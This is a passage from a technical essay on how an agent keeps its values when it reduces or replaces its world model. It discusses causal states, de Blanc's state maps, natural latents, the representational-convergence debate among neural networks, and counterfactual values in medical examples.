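Now suppose the agent follows a fixed policy of leaving the bit alone at most twice before tossing again. Only finitely many beliefs can arise, and a finite model is enough to predict what the agent will do and see. But that model leaves out distinctions the agent would need if it changed its policy. After three readings under the old policy, the agent always tosses again, so the next reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the three readings were all 1s or all 0s. The reduced model therefore merges the two cases. If the agent instead left the bit alone, it should expect a 1 with probability about 0.9 after three 1s and about 0.1 after three 0s. An agent should therefore consider all the actions open to it when it reduces its model, just as it should when it compares two models.

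The result also depends on whether the agent wants to predict the future or reconstruct the past. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) defines reverse causal states by grouping futures that give the same probabilities for the past. The number of reverse causal states can differ from the number of forward ones. Suppose someone picks at random from a fair coin, a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, shows the agent the chosen coin and tosses it once. To predict the toss, the agent has to distinguish all three coins, which takes 1.585 bits. To infer the coin from the toss alone, it only has to distinguish heads from tails, which takes 1 bit.

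Ellison and colleagues found that most of the processes in their survey behave differently forward and in reverse. One of their examples has finitely many causal states in one direction and infinitely many in the other. The source that never emits two 0s in a row is an exception, because it has two causal states in each direction, with the same probabilities. The next symbol determines its reverse state, so its reverse states are the states of the early-toss model.

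An agent that wants to find out who caused an accident may need distinctions that a model reduced for prediction leaves out. For a similar purpose, Rosas and colleagues propose models that run backwards to trace how an AI system under test reached an undesirable outcome.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the exact probabilities are known and that predictions use only the process's own past. An agent that estimates probabilities from data may merge two states because it hasn't yet seen them behave differently. The merger of B-heads and B-tails, like any finding of equivalence, would have to be reconsidered if a new instrument could detect the coin.

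### Needed for prediction, or real?

Shalizi and Crutchfield call these states "causal" in what they describe as an extremely weak sense. It is based on David Hume's idea that a cause is just an event that its effect regularly follows, but their version only requires the probabilities of what follows to be fixed. Their theorems are about patterns in observations and don't rule out further hidden events. The theorems therefore don show that causal states are the real causes of what the agent observes, although the name may suggest this, as may their phrase about dividing a process "at the joints", which comes from Plato.

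Two worlds could produce the same observations even if only one of them contains the hidden coin. An agent that reduces its model will arrive at A and B in both worlds, so the result is no evidence about whether the coin exists. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that one could "trivially elaborate internal states" while still generating the same observations. They use this to explain why the memory of a process should be measured by its smallest predictor, but it also means that a process could have more internal states than that predictor.

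Shalizi and Crutchfield apply Occam's razor, the principle of not using more than a task requires, to memory. Saving memory is a good reason to calculate with a smaller model, but to conclude that the coin probably doesn't exist, the agent must also assume that smaller models are more likely to be true. AIXI has an assumption of this kind built in, and many realists defend one. Even so, an agent that judged truth by the number of bits stored would not always favor the causal-state model. For the source that repeats symbols 55% of the time, it would prefer the best generator, which is less than half the size of the causal-state model. For the source that never emits two 0s, it would have no preference, because the early-toss model and the causal-state model are the same size.

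One could also dismiss the coin by saying that claims about it mean nothing to the agent. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) describes an agent that only observes, uses the ε-machine as its internal model, and interprets its observations through its predictions. If things could have meaning for an agent only through prediction, the claim "the hidden coin landed heads" would mean nothing to it. This view is close to verificationism, and a realist would reject it. The three theorems hold on either view.

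An agent that hasn't settled the matter can predict with A and B and keep the three-state model, with a note that B-heads and B-tails both correspond to B.

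## Matching the hidden variables of two models that predict alike

If an agent's utility function depends on a hidden variable that the causal states leave out, the agent has to find a counterpart for that variable in the new model before it can switch. De Blanc gives a method for seeking the best overall match, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about which hidden variables are certain to have a counterpart.

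### De Blanc's search for a map

In de Blanc's notation, the matrix Tˣ gives a model's probabilities of moving between hidden states after action *x*, and the matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The agent needs a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, which means it may send a new state to several old states with different probabilities. The new state *s* is then worth the average of the old states' values:

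U₁(*s*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> φ(*r* | *s*) U₀(*r*)

If φ maps a new state to two old states with probability ½ each, and the old states have values 0 and 1, then the new state has value ½.

De Blanc wants the map φ to depend on how the states behave. If the two models are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should pair up the identical states, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, ψ, from the old states to the new, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. The agent can look up the result of an action in a state of the new model directly in T₁ˣ, or it can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The two results should be close, and so should the two models' forecasts of what the agent will see.

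The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a true distribution P and an approximation Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

This is zero if the distributions are the same. If an outcome is certain under P and has probability ½ under Q, the divergence is 1 bit, and if Q gives it only ⅛, the divergence is 3 bits. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all states and chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total:

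Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra factor in the two terms with A. It must be a slip, because the matrices would not multiply, and the text of the paper describes the version above.)

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's old model, the corridor has four places. The agent can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into a wall, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

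A computer search started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. Such a search can stop before it finds the best map, so de Blanc ran it ten times and took the best result. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, under which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step to the right adds 1 |
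|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Under its original goal, the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. How to translate the other goal is less clear. Its translated values rise by 1, ½, ½ and 1, but one could also argue for an even rise of ¾ per step. The old utility function doesn't settle this, because it wasn't defined over five places. An agent that prefers the even rise relies on a further preference for smooth utility functions.

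### What the score leaves out

The two corridors make different predictions: walking from one end to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one, so no map can bring the total to zero. For equivalent models the total can sometimes reach zero, even when the translation loses something the agent cared about. Suppose the old model is the three-state one with the hidden coin, and the new one has only states A and B. The best map sends B to B-heads and B-tails with probability ½ each, and its total is zero. If B-heads was worth 1 and B-tails 0, then B is worth ½. The score ignores the agent's utility function, as does the procedure for merging states.

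The score also cannot distinguish states that behave in the same way. Suppose both ends of the corridor look alike to the agent, and its only actions are to stay put and to step in a random direction. The corridor is then symmetrical, so a map that swaps the ends scores exactly as well as the correct one. An agent already at the right end, where it wanted to be, might adopt the swapped map and set off for the left end. If the agent could choose to step right, the swapped map would score poorly, because that step leaves the agent in place at the right end but moves it at the left end.

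The agent could prevent this by requiring the map to match its current beliefs about its location, which de Blanc's score ignores. That would not help an agent with no idea which end it was at.

One objection to the whole approach is that an agent rarely has to search for a map, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests one. The corridor agent probably discovered the fifth place by walking from end to end and counting four steps instead of three. If so, it already knows which end is which. Similarly, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light and also included a rule for combining them. That rule agrees with the old one at low speeds, so physicists knew what the new theory's velocities corresponded to in the old theory.

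This objection is weaker when the two models predict alike, because no evidence favors the new model and the agent therefore can't use such evidence to find a map. The agent may still have a map if it derived one model from the other, for example by rewriting its equations to save computation, because the derivation shows what happened to each variable. If it learned the second model separately or got it from another agent, it has to find a map some other way.

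### Hidden variables that are certain to have a match

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities for two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. These might be readings from two places or two times. Each model has a hidden variable Λ that explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once we fix its value λ:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ)

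Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. For an agent that changes models, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one. If λ<sub>A</sub> = *g*(λ<sub>B</sub>), the agent can translate its utility function by setting U<sub>B</sub>(λ<sub>B</sub>) = U<sub>A</sub>(*g*(λ<sub>B</sub>)).

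Alice can be sure if and only if her variable also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means she could work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

To see why this is enough, suppose that Alice's variable is a natural latent but Bob's does not determine it. Then for some value of Bob's variable, Alice's could be, say, either 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable on their own, so each must sometimes indicate 0 and sometimes 1 while Bob's variable keeps that value. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so occasionally X₁ would indicate 0 while X₂ indicated 1. That can't happen, because both always reveal the same value. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's.

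The proof that the redundancy condition is also necessary is shorter. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. Mediation then holds because X₁, once fixed, can no longer vary with X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob's variable is a natural latent too, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels.

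In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The first hundred rolls give a reasonable estimate of the die's bias, and so do the next hundred, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. If some set of activations in Bob's network explains the dependence between these two sets of rolls, those activations must therefore approximately encode the bias, even if the rest of the network is messy.

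### One shared bit, and two bits that usually agree

Suppose X₁ consists of the bits S and N₁, and X₂ consists of S and N₂, where S is a fair bit and N₁ and N₂ are private noise. Alice uses S as her hidden variable. S explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, and she can read it from either one, so it is a natural latent. Bob might use S, S together with N₁, or the whole of X₂, all of which contain S. If Alice's utility is 1 when S = 1 and 0 otherwise, her utility function translates into any of Bob's models without loss.

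The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. If Bob uses S together with N₁ and cares about N₁, nothing in Alice's hidden variable matches N₁. An agent moving from Bob's model to Alice's would have to look for N₁ among its observations instead.

Suppose the agent can't set either of the two fair bits from the earlier example, which agree 90% of the time. A variable that can be determined from either bit alone must be a function of the first bit and also a function of the second. Since all four combinations of the bits can occur, that variable must be constant. A constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists.

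Alice may then use the first bit as her hidden variable while Bob uses the second. Both choices satisfy mediation and both models make the same predictions, but Bob's variable leaves part of Alice's undetermined:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 when "the hidden bit" is 1. If it switches from Alice's model to Bob's and assumes the phrase means the same thing in both, it will assign the wrong value 10% of the time. An uncertain map like de Blanc's would do better by assigning utility 0.9 when Bob's bit is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, but this only averages over the missing information. A third model could include a separate hidden fair bit that each observed bit copies with probability 0.947, so that the observed bits still agree 90% of the time. When the observed bits differ, this hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no observation the agent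 makes would settle which.

The theorem has an approximate version for such cases. The information about Alice's variable that is missing from Bob's is at most the sum of three errors, measured in bits: the amount by which mediation fails, the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing X₁ alone, and the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₂ alone. For the two bits, the errors are 0, 0 and 0.469, and when Bob chooses the second bit, the missing information equals this limit. If the bits agreed 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.081 bits.

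Large amounts of data often bring the limit close to zero. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority side, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the first. The coin's bias explains all the dependence between the batches, so the bias must also determine the first batch's majority side to within 0.058 bits.

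### How far the guarantee reaches

Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as their physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, one small region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and regions that are not too close together are approximately independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those regions and explains the dependence between them must contain a counterpart to temperature. This result is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose new quantum model had no obvious place for its goal.

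The result is odder for the programmer who defined temperature by motion through absolute space. That quantity is 46 degrees higher in the model with drift than in the model at rest, but it is an approximate natural latent in both, and the function that connects the two versions subtracts 46. An agent that used this function would keep aiming for 20 °C on the thermometer instead of cooling the room to −26 °C. It would have matched the two quantities by their relation to the observations rather than their definitions. That suits an agent that cares about warmth, but an agent that cared about absolute motion itself would have lost its goal.

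An exact natural latent is a function of the observations, so models that make the same predictions agree on the probability of each of its values. The theorem also shows that the new model's hidden variable contains the latent. There is no such guarantee for facts that leave no trace in the observations, such as whether the missing person is happy or how a colony beyond the cosmic horizon is faring.

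The theorem doesn't include actions either. An agent would need the same function to connect the two hidden variables under every plan it considers. If one plan involved tampering with the sensor that produces X₁, for example, that sensor might no longer reveal the hidden variable.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises the further problem that Alice and Bob may agree only approximately about the observations. Suppose both believe that two recorders will stay blank with probability 0.999. If the recorders don't stay blank, Alice expects both to record the same random message of 10,000 bits, and Bob expects two unrelated messages of that length. Their models differ by at most 0.001 in the probability of any event. Alice's natural latent is the shared message, if there is one. Bob's is whether the recorders are blank, which leaves an average of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 bits of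 Alice's variable undetermined. An agent that has estimated its models from data can't rule out gaps of this kind.

A looser, "stochastic" definition of a natural latent requires each part of the data to give as much information about the hidden variable as all the data together, even if that is not enough to determine it. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, wherever a variable of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind also exists, to a comparable degree of approximation. The researchers could not fix an error in their original proof, but they found a new proof a year later.

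### Similarities between trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to converge on similar hidden variables much of the time. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks also contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success in merging different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper. It predicts that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

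Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, they found the ten images with the closest representations, and the ten captions with representations closest to that of the image's own caption. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both groups of ten. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

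Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) weakened this evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave* by repeating the comparison with much more data. The average overlap between the networks' nearest neighbours was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 items and 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, two networks may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. With more items to compare, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision network and a caption about the same model of car for the language network. The overlap between networks of the same type did not fall this way. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks agree about broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not close the gap.

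Some of the apparent similarity is also due to chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs so that images no longer matched their captions, then measured how similar the networks still appeared. Wider networks scored higher on global measures, which use all the distances between items. Deeper networks also scored higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best result. When the study corrected for both effects, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures, though items still had similar close neighbours across networks.

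*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison confused scale with the kind of thing being compared. The paper links all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length and counts the links that two networks share. By this measure, convergence was global as well as local, but the networks agreed much less about the lengths of the links.

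Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to the measures. In the image–text pairs they studied, about 88% of the shared links in these trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly captures the same information as the local one. They say Koepke and colleagues found a drop at least partly because ten neighbours cover a much shorter distance in a larger collection. They also argue that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because it applies to the best result over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, one common global measure kept its trend. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

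Even the favourable results are only indirect evidence that an agent could translate its values. If two networks have similar lists of neighbours, they group things in similar ways, but a particular variable in one need not be a function of the variables in the other. A goal that depends on a broad category, such as whether a dog is in the room, probably has a better chance of a match than one that depends on a fine detail.

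We also don't know why networks resemble each other. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that systems develop similar representations where they share constraints such as senses, data and objectives, and that they do not all converge on a single best world model. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that a larger brain and more data would give a bee human representations. Most of the networks in these studies learned from photographs and text that people made. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the networks' similarity tells us little about an agent with very different sensors or goals.

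The networks in these comparisons also make different predictions, since one handles images and the other text. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) analyses networks that do the same task. For a certain class of networks, if two of them give exactly the same probabilities and a diversity condition holds, their representations match up to an invertible linear transformation. But as with Alice's and Bob's recorders, nearly equal predictions do not guarantee a match, because two networks can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar representations.

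### Orbits and board games

A network can also predict very well without the hidden variables that a physicist would look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions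 and velocities.

This test may have been partly unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a record of the orbit contains little information about it. But the data did include the distance, so this can't explain why some of the formulas left distance out.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a network's hidden variables depend on how much of the past it receives as input. They used a simpler simulation in which every planet orbits the same sun, and tested how well a linear formula could calculate certain quantities from the network's activations.

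| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force on the planet | R² for the shape of its ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given only two positions, the network computed forces, as Newton did. Given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, and predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues treat these as two different world models, and consider only the Newtonian one a real understanding of the mechanism.

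In this simulation, however, an agent could translate between the two networks. A planet's ellipse and its position on that ellipse at one time determine its position at every other time, and the agent could work out both from any short stretch of the orbit. Together they form a natural latent between two stretches of the orbit, so a hidden variable in the Newtonian network that explained the dependence between those stretches would have to contain them. The planet's position determines the force on it, so an agent with a goal about forces could keep that goal after switching to the ellipse-fitting network. It would have to calculate the force itself, though, because that network represents the force less precisely.

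Othello may be a harder case. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games until about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers further trained one network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Such boards can lead to different legal moves later, so even a model built only for prediction should distinguish them. An agent that used the hidden states of one of these networks might give the same value to a winning board and a losing one.

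## Testing whether an agent's values survive merging

An agent that merges states or models because they make the same predictions can lose a distinction it cares about. It can check for this before merging them by comparing the values it assigns to them.

### The test and its error bound

Let U be the agent's utility function on the states of its old model, and let *m*(*s*) be the merged state that the old state *s* becomes part of. To carry its values over without loss, the agent needs a new function V on the merged states such that

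V(*m*(*s*)) = U(*s*) for every old state *s*

Such a function exists exactly when U gives the same value to states that merge with each other. If V exists and two states *s* and *t* merge, then *m*(*s*) = *m*(*t*), so U(*s*) = V(*m*(*s*)) = V(*m*(*t*)) = U(*t*). Conversely, if U gives the same value to states that merge with each other, the agent can give each merged state the value its members share, and the equation holds.

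If U(*s*) and U(*t*) differ by *d*, any single number *v* is wrong by at least *d*/2 about one of them. The two errors, |U(*s*) − *v*| and |U(*t*) − *v*|, add up to at least *d*, so they can't both be smaller than *d*/2. The midpoint minimizes the larger error. For example, de Blanc's map gave B a value of ½, which is wrong by ½ about both B-heads and B-tails, and any other number would be further off about one of them. When more than two states merge, *d* is the gap between the highest value and the lowest.

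A utility function defined on observations, such as AIXI's, always passes the test as long as the agent keeps its records. A utility function defined on hidden variables can pass too. For example, an agent that only wants the source to be in state A loses nothing by merging B-heads and B-tails, because it gives both a value of 0.

### When an average is good enough

An agent that ranks plans by expected utility can sometimes fail the test without changing how it ranks them. Suppose again that B-heads is worth 1 and B-tails 0, and that the hidden coin is fair whatever the agent does. Valuing B at ½ is wrong for every toss but right on average, so every plan keeps its expected utility.

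The agent now gets a device that makes the next hidden toss land heads with probability 0.9. Using it lowers the value of a visit to B by 0.1 and changes nothing the agent observes. In the old model, a visit to B is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the device and 0.5 without it. In the merged model, B is worth 0.5 before the deduction whether or not the agent uses the device, so using it only loses 0.1 and the agent stops.

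The agent could repair this by recording when it used the device and valuing those visits to B at 0.9. But that figure comes from the old model. In an equivalent model where the device does not affect the coin, the same visits would be worth only 0.5, and no observation could show which figure is right. An agent can average over hidden states within one model because the model gives their probabilities, but two equivalent models can disagree about those probabilities.

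The agent applies the test to two models by comparing the expected utility of the same plan under each. If the two expected utilities differ by *d*, the single value a merged model gives that plan must differ from at least one of them by at least *d*/2.

A failure of this kind doesn't always affect what the agent does. Suppose two models differ only over whether a distant civilisation is flourishing, which the agent values at 1,000 and can't affect. Every plan is worth 1,000 more under one model than under the other, so the plans rank the same under both. The ranking can change only if the difference in value is larger for some plans than for others.

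### A colony that can never send a message

In the essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant galaxy supercluster. By the time the ship arrives and sets up a colony, the expansion of the universe has accelerated so much that the colonists can never send a message back. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch would be worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live there.

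Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1,000 to the colony and -100 to the launch. In one model, the ship continues past the horizon beyond which its signals can't reach the agent, while in the other it stops existing at the horizon. The agent's observations are the same in both models, because the ship sends the same signals before reaching the horizon and no signal could arrive from beyond it.

If the colony persists, launching is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900. If the ship vanishes, launching is worth −100. Staying at home is worth 0 under both models. The value of launching therefore differs by 1,000 between the models, and the better choice depends on which model is true.

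An agent that merged the models would have to assign launching a single value, which would be off by at least 500 for one of them. If it used the midpoint, 400, it would launch, and it would lose 100 if the ship vanished. An agent that kept only the distinctions that change its predictions would drop the colony from its model. It would then expect only a loss from launching, so it would stay at home, and it would miss out on 900 if the colony would have persisted. The test gives this result whether or not the agent has good reason to believe in the colony.

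Even an error of 500 can be harmless if another consideration leads the agent to the same choice under both models. If the launch also tested an engine that the agent could use at home, and the test was worth 150, launching would be worth 1,050 under one model and 50 under the other, so the agent would launch either way.

### A drug whose victims no experiment can identify

The colony is out of the agent's reach, but values about people within reach, such as hospital patients, can also fail the test. Suppose half of all patients with some disease die whether or not they take a certain drug. In the fixed-fate model, the drug does nothing, so the same people die either way. In the reversal model, the drug saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone else. The table shows what each model implies for 100 patients.

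| | Fixed-fate model | Reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Would live only with the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Would live only without the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Would die with or without the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Survivors if everyone takes the drug | 50 | 50 |
| Survivors if no one takes the drug | 50 | 50 |

A randomised trial measures only the survival rates in the last two rows, which are the same in both models. To fill in the other rows, a researcher would have to see the same patient both take the drug and not take it.

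Suppose a doctor's utility function gives +1 for each life saved and −2 for each person killed by treatment. Treating all 100 patients is worth 0 in the fixed-fate model and 50 × 1 − 50 × 2 = −50 in the reversal model. Withholding the drug is worth 0 in both. If the doctor merges the models, they must assign a single value to treating, and that value will be off by at least 25 for one of the models. Other models lie between these two. Because the drug leaves the survival rate unchanged, it must kill as many people as it saves. If it saves *k* patients, treating is worth *k* − 2*k* = −*k*, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 50.

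*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two models with the same structure. A patient who took a treatment and died would certainly have died without it in one model, and would certainly have lived without it in the other.

The pair illustrates a hierarchy of causal questions named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The hierarchy has three levels: seeing (what one observation suggests about another), doing (what happens if someone intervenes), and imagining (what would have happened if someone had acted differently). In the example of two bits that agree 90% of the time, the models match on seeing but differ on doing, while the two drug models match on both and differ on imagining.

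Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are typical. If someone picks a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, there is zero probability that experiments on it can settle every question about what would have happened. There are exceptions, such as a model in which the outcome always copies the treatment, so that no patient's response is in doubt. The gap also isn't guaranteed to be large. In another of their examples, a slight change to a model leaves the results of every experiment the same and raises the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure by only 0.005. A doctor whose values depended on that probability might barely notice the difference.

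*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that people weigh harm as this doctor does. It compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. Out of every 100 patients, however, the second treatment kills 10 who would have recovered on their own. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, which harms no one.

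They define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead, such as giving no treatment. Benefit is how much better off the person is than they would have been under the default action. An agent with harm aversion λ counts each unit of harm 1 + λ times. When λ is 0, the two treatments are equally good, because benefit minus harm is 30 lives per 100 patients for both. When λ is 1, harm counts double, as it does for our doctor. The treatment that harms no one is still worth 30, but the other is worth 40 − 2 × 10 = 20. To calculate these numbers, an agent needs a causal model of how patients respond, since the recovery rates alone don't determine them.

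### Which values an experiment can settle

The doctor's values fail the test because they weigh harm and benefit unequally. To see why, let *y*₁ be 1 if a patient would live with the drug and 0 otherwise, and let *y*₀ be the same for going without it. The drug saves the patient if *y*₁(1 − *y*₀) = 1 and kills the patient if *y*₀(1 − *y*₁) = 1. If a life saved counts +1 and a person killed counts −1, the value of treating is

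*y*₁(1 − *y*₀) − *y*₀(1 − *y*₁) = *y*₁ − *y*₀

The products cancel. Added up over all patients, this is the number who would survive with the drug minus the number who would survive without it, and a trial can estimate both. If killing counts −2 instead, the value becomes

*y*₁ − 2*y*₀ + *y*₀*y*₁

The last term is 1 only for patients who would live either way. The fixed-fate model has 50 such patients and the reversal model has none, which accounts for the whole difference between 0 and −50.

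Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that every option has some chance of being chosen, and that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice does not depend on how they would respond. A randomised trial meets both conditions. The data then determine the difference in expected value between any two policies exactly when the utility function is a sum of terms that each depend on what would happen under a single option. They call such functions additive. They also allow one extra term that can combine the outcomes in any way, as long as it is the same whatever the agent decides. This term drops out when the agent compares plans, as the value of the distant civilisation does.

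An agent can care about what would have happened and still have values that an experiment can settle. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The judge regrets detaining anyone who would have committed no crime if released. Suppose 80% of comparable people who were released committed no crime. Then every equivalent model implies that if the judge detains 100 such people, about 80 of those detentions will be unnecessary. The models can differ on which 80, but the judge's total regret is the same in all of them.

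Values that are not additive can still lead to the same choice under every equivalent model. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the example of a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% of those who go without it. Of every 100 patients, at least 28 must recover because of the treatment, and at most 49 can. If *b* patients benefit, then *b* − 28 are harmed, so on the doctor's scale treating is worth

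*b* − 2(*b* − 28) = 56 − *b*

This lies between 7 and 28, so the doctor should treat the patients whichever model is true. The choice could depend on the model only if the doctor counted harm more than about 2.3 times (49/21) as heavily as benefit.

More information about the patients can narrow the range further. Suppose a blood test picks out a group of patients who always live with the drug and always die without it, while the remaining patients always die with it and always live without it. A trial that recorded the test results would rule out the fixed-fate model.

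### How common such failures are

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, argues that human values depend mostly on hidden variables in people's world models. People care about trees and cars, about whether a smiling person is actually happy, and about the happiness of people they will never meet. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to these hidden variables, and to explain what it means for them to correspond.

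If the essay is right, most human values are not defined on observations, so they don't pass the test automatically, though many probably pass anyway. For example, a tree affects what we see and touch in so many ways that two models with the same predictions will rarely differ on whether it is there. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, can be built from natural latents, which are certain to have a counterpart in any equivalent model that explains the same dependence in the data.

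Other values fail the test without affecting any decision. Wentworth points out that a person's behaviour can't show how much they value the happiness of people whom their choices never affect. For the same reason, a person who merged two models that differed only about those people would keep making the same choices. Wentworth adds that an agent doesn't need to work out its total utility, only how that total changes with the variables the agent can influence.

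Wentworth's example of a hidden genocide shows how merging too early can cause failures. An AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds, mass graves appear in pictures of the news, and the person ranks these low. The AI may conclude that the person only wants to keep mass killings out of the news. The worlds with and without the hidden genocide are equivalent only in what the pictures show, and a visitor to the country could tell them apart. An agent that compares models on a narrow set of observations will merge many things that people value differently, even if merging fully equivalent models would rarely cause trouble.

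The failures that remain concern facts that leave no trace but depend on what the agent does. Harm is a more ordinary case than the colony. Richens and colleagues note that the duty to do no harm is central to medical ethics, and that a court must establish significant harm before finding someone negligent. On their definition of harm, both require comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. An agent that gave such duties extra weight, as many people do, would often have values that no experiment could settle, though in a case like the 49% treatment this would not change its decision.

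### The reply that such values are confused

A verificationist could reply that the values are at fault, not the merger. On this view, the claim that a treated patient would have lived without the drug has no meaning beyond the survival rates, so the doctor who prefers the fixed-fate model to the reversal model is drawing a meaningless distinction.

Dawid and Senn come close to this position. They argue that thinking of a patient as already having one outcome with treatment and another without it makes sense only if the universe is fully deterministic. Even then, they say, we lack the information to use those outcomes, so imagining what we could do with it is pointless. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's proposal to choose patients' treatments by counterfactual analysis "utterly meaningless".

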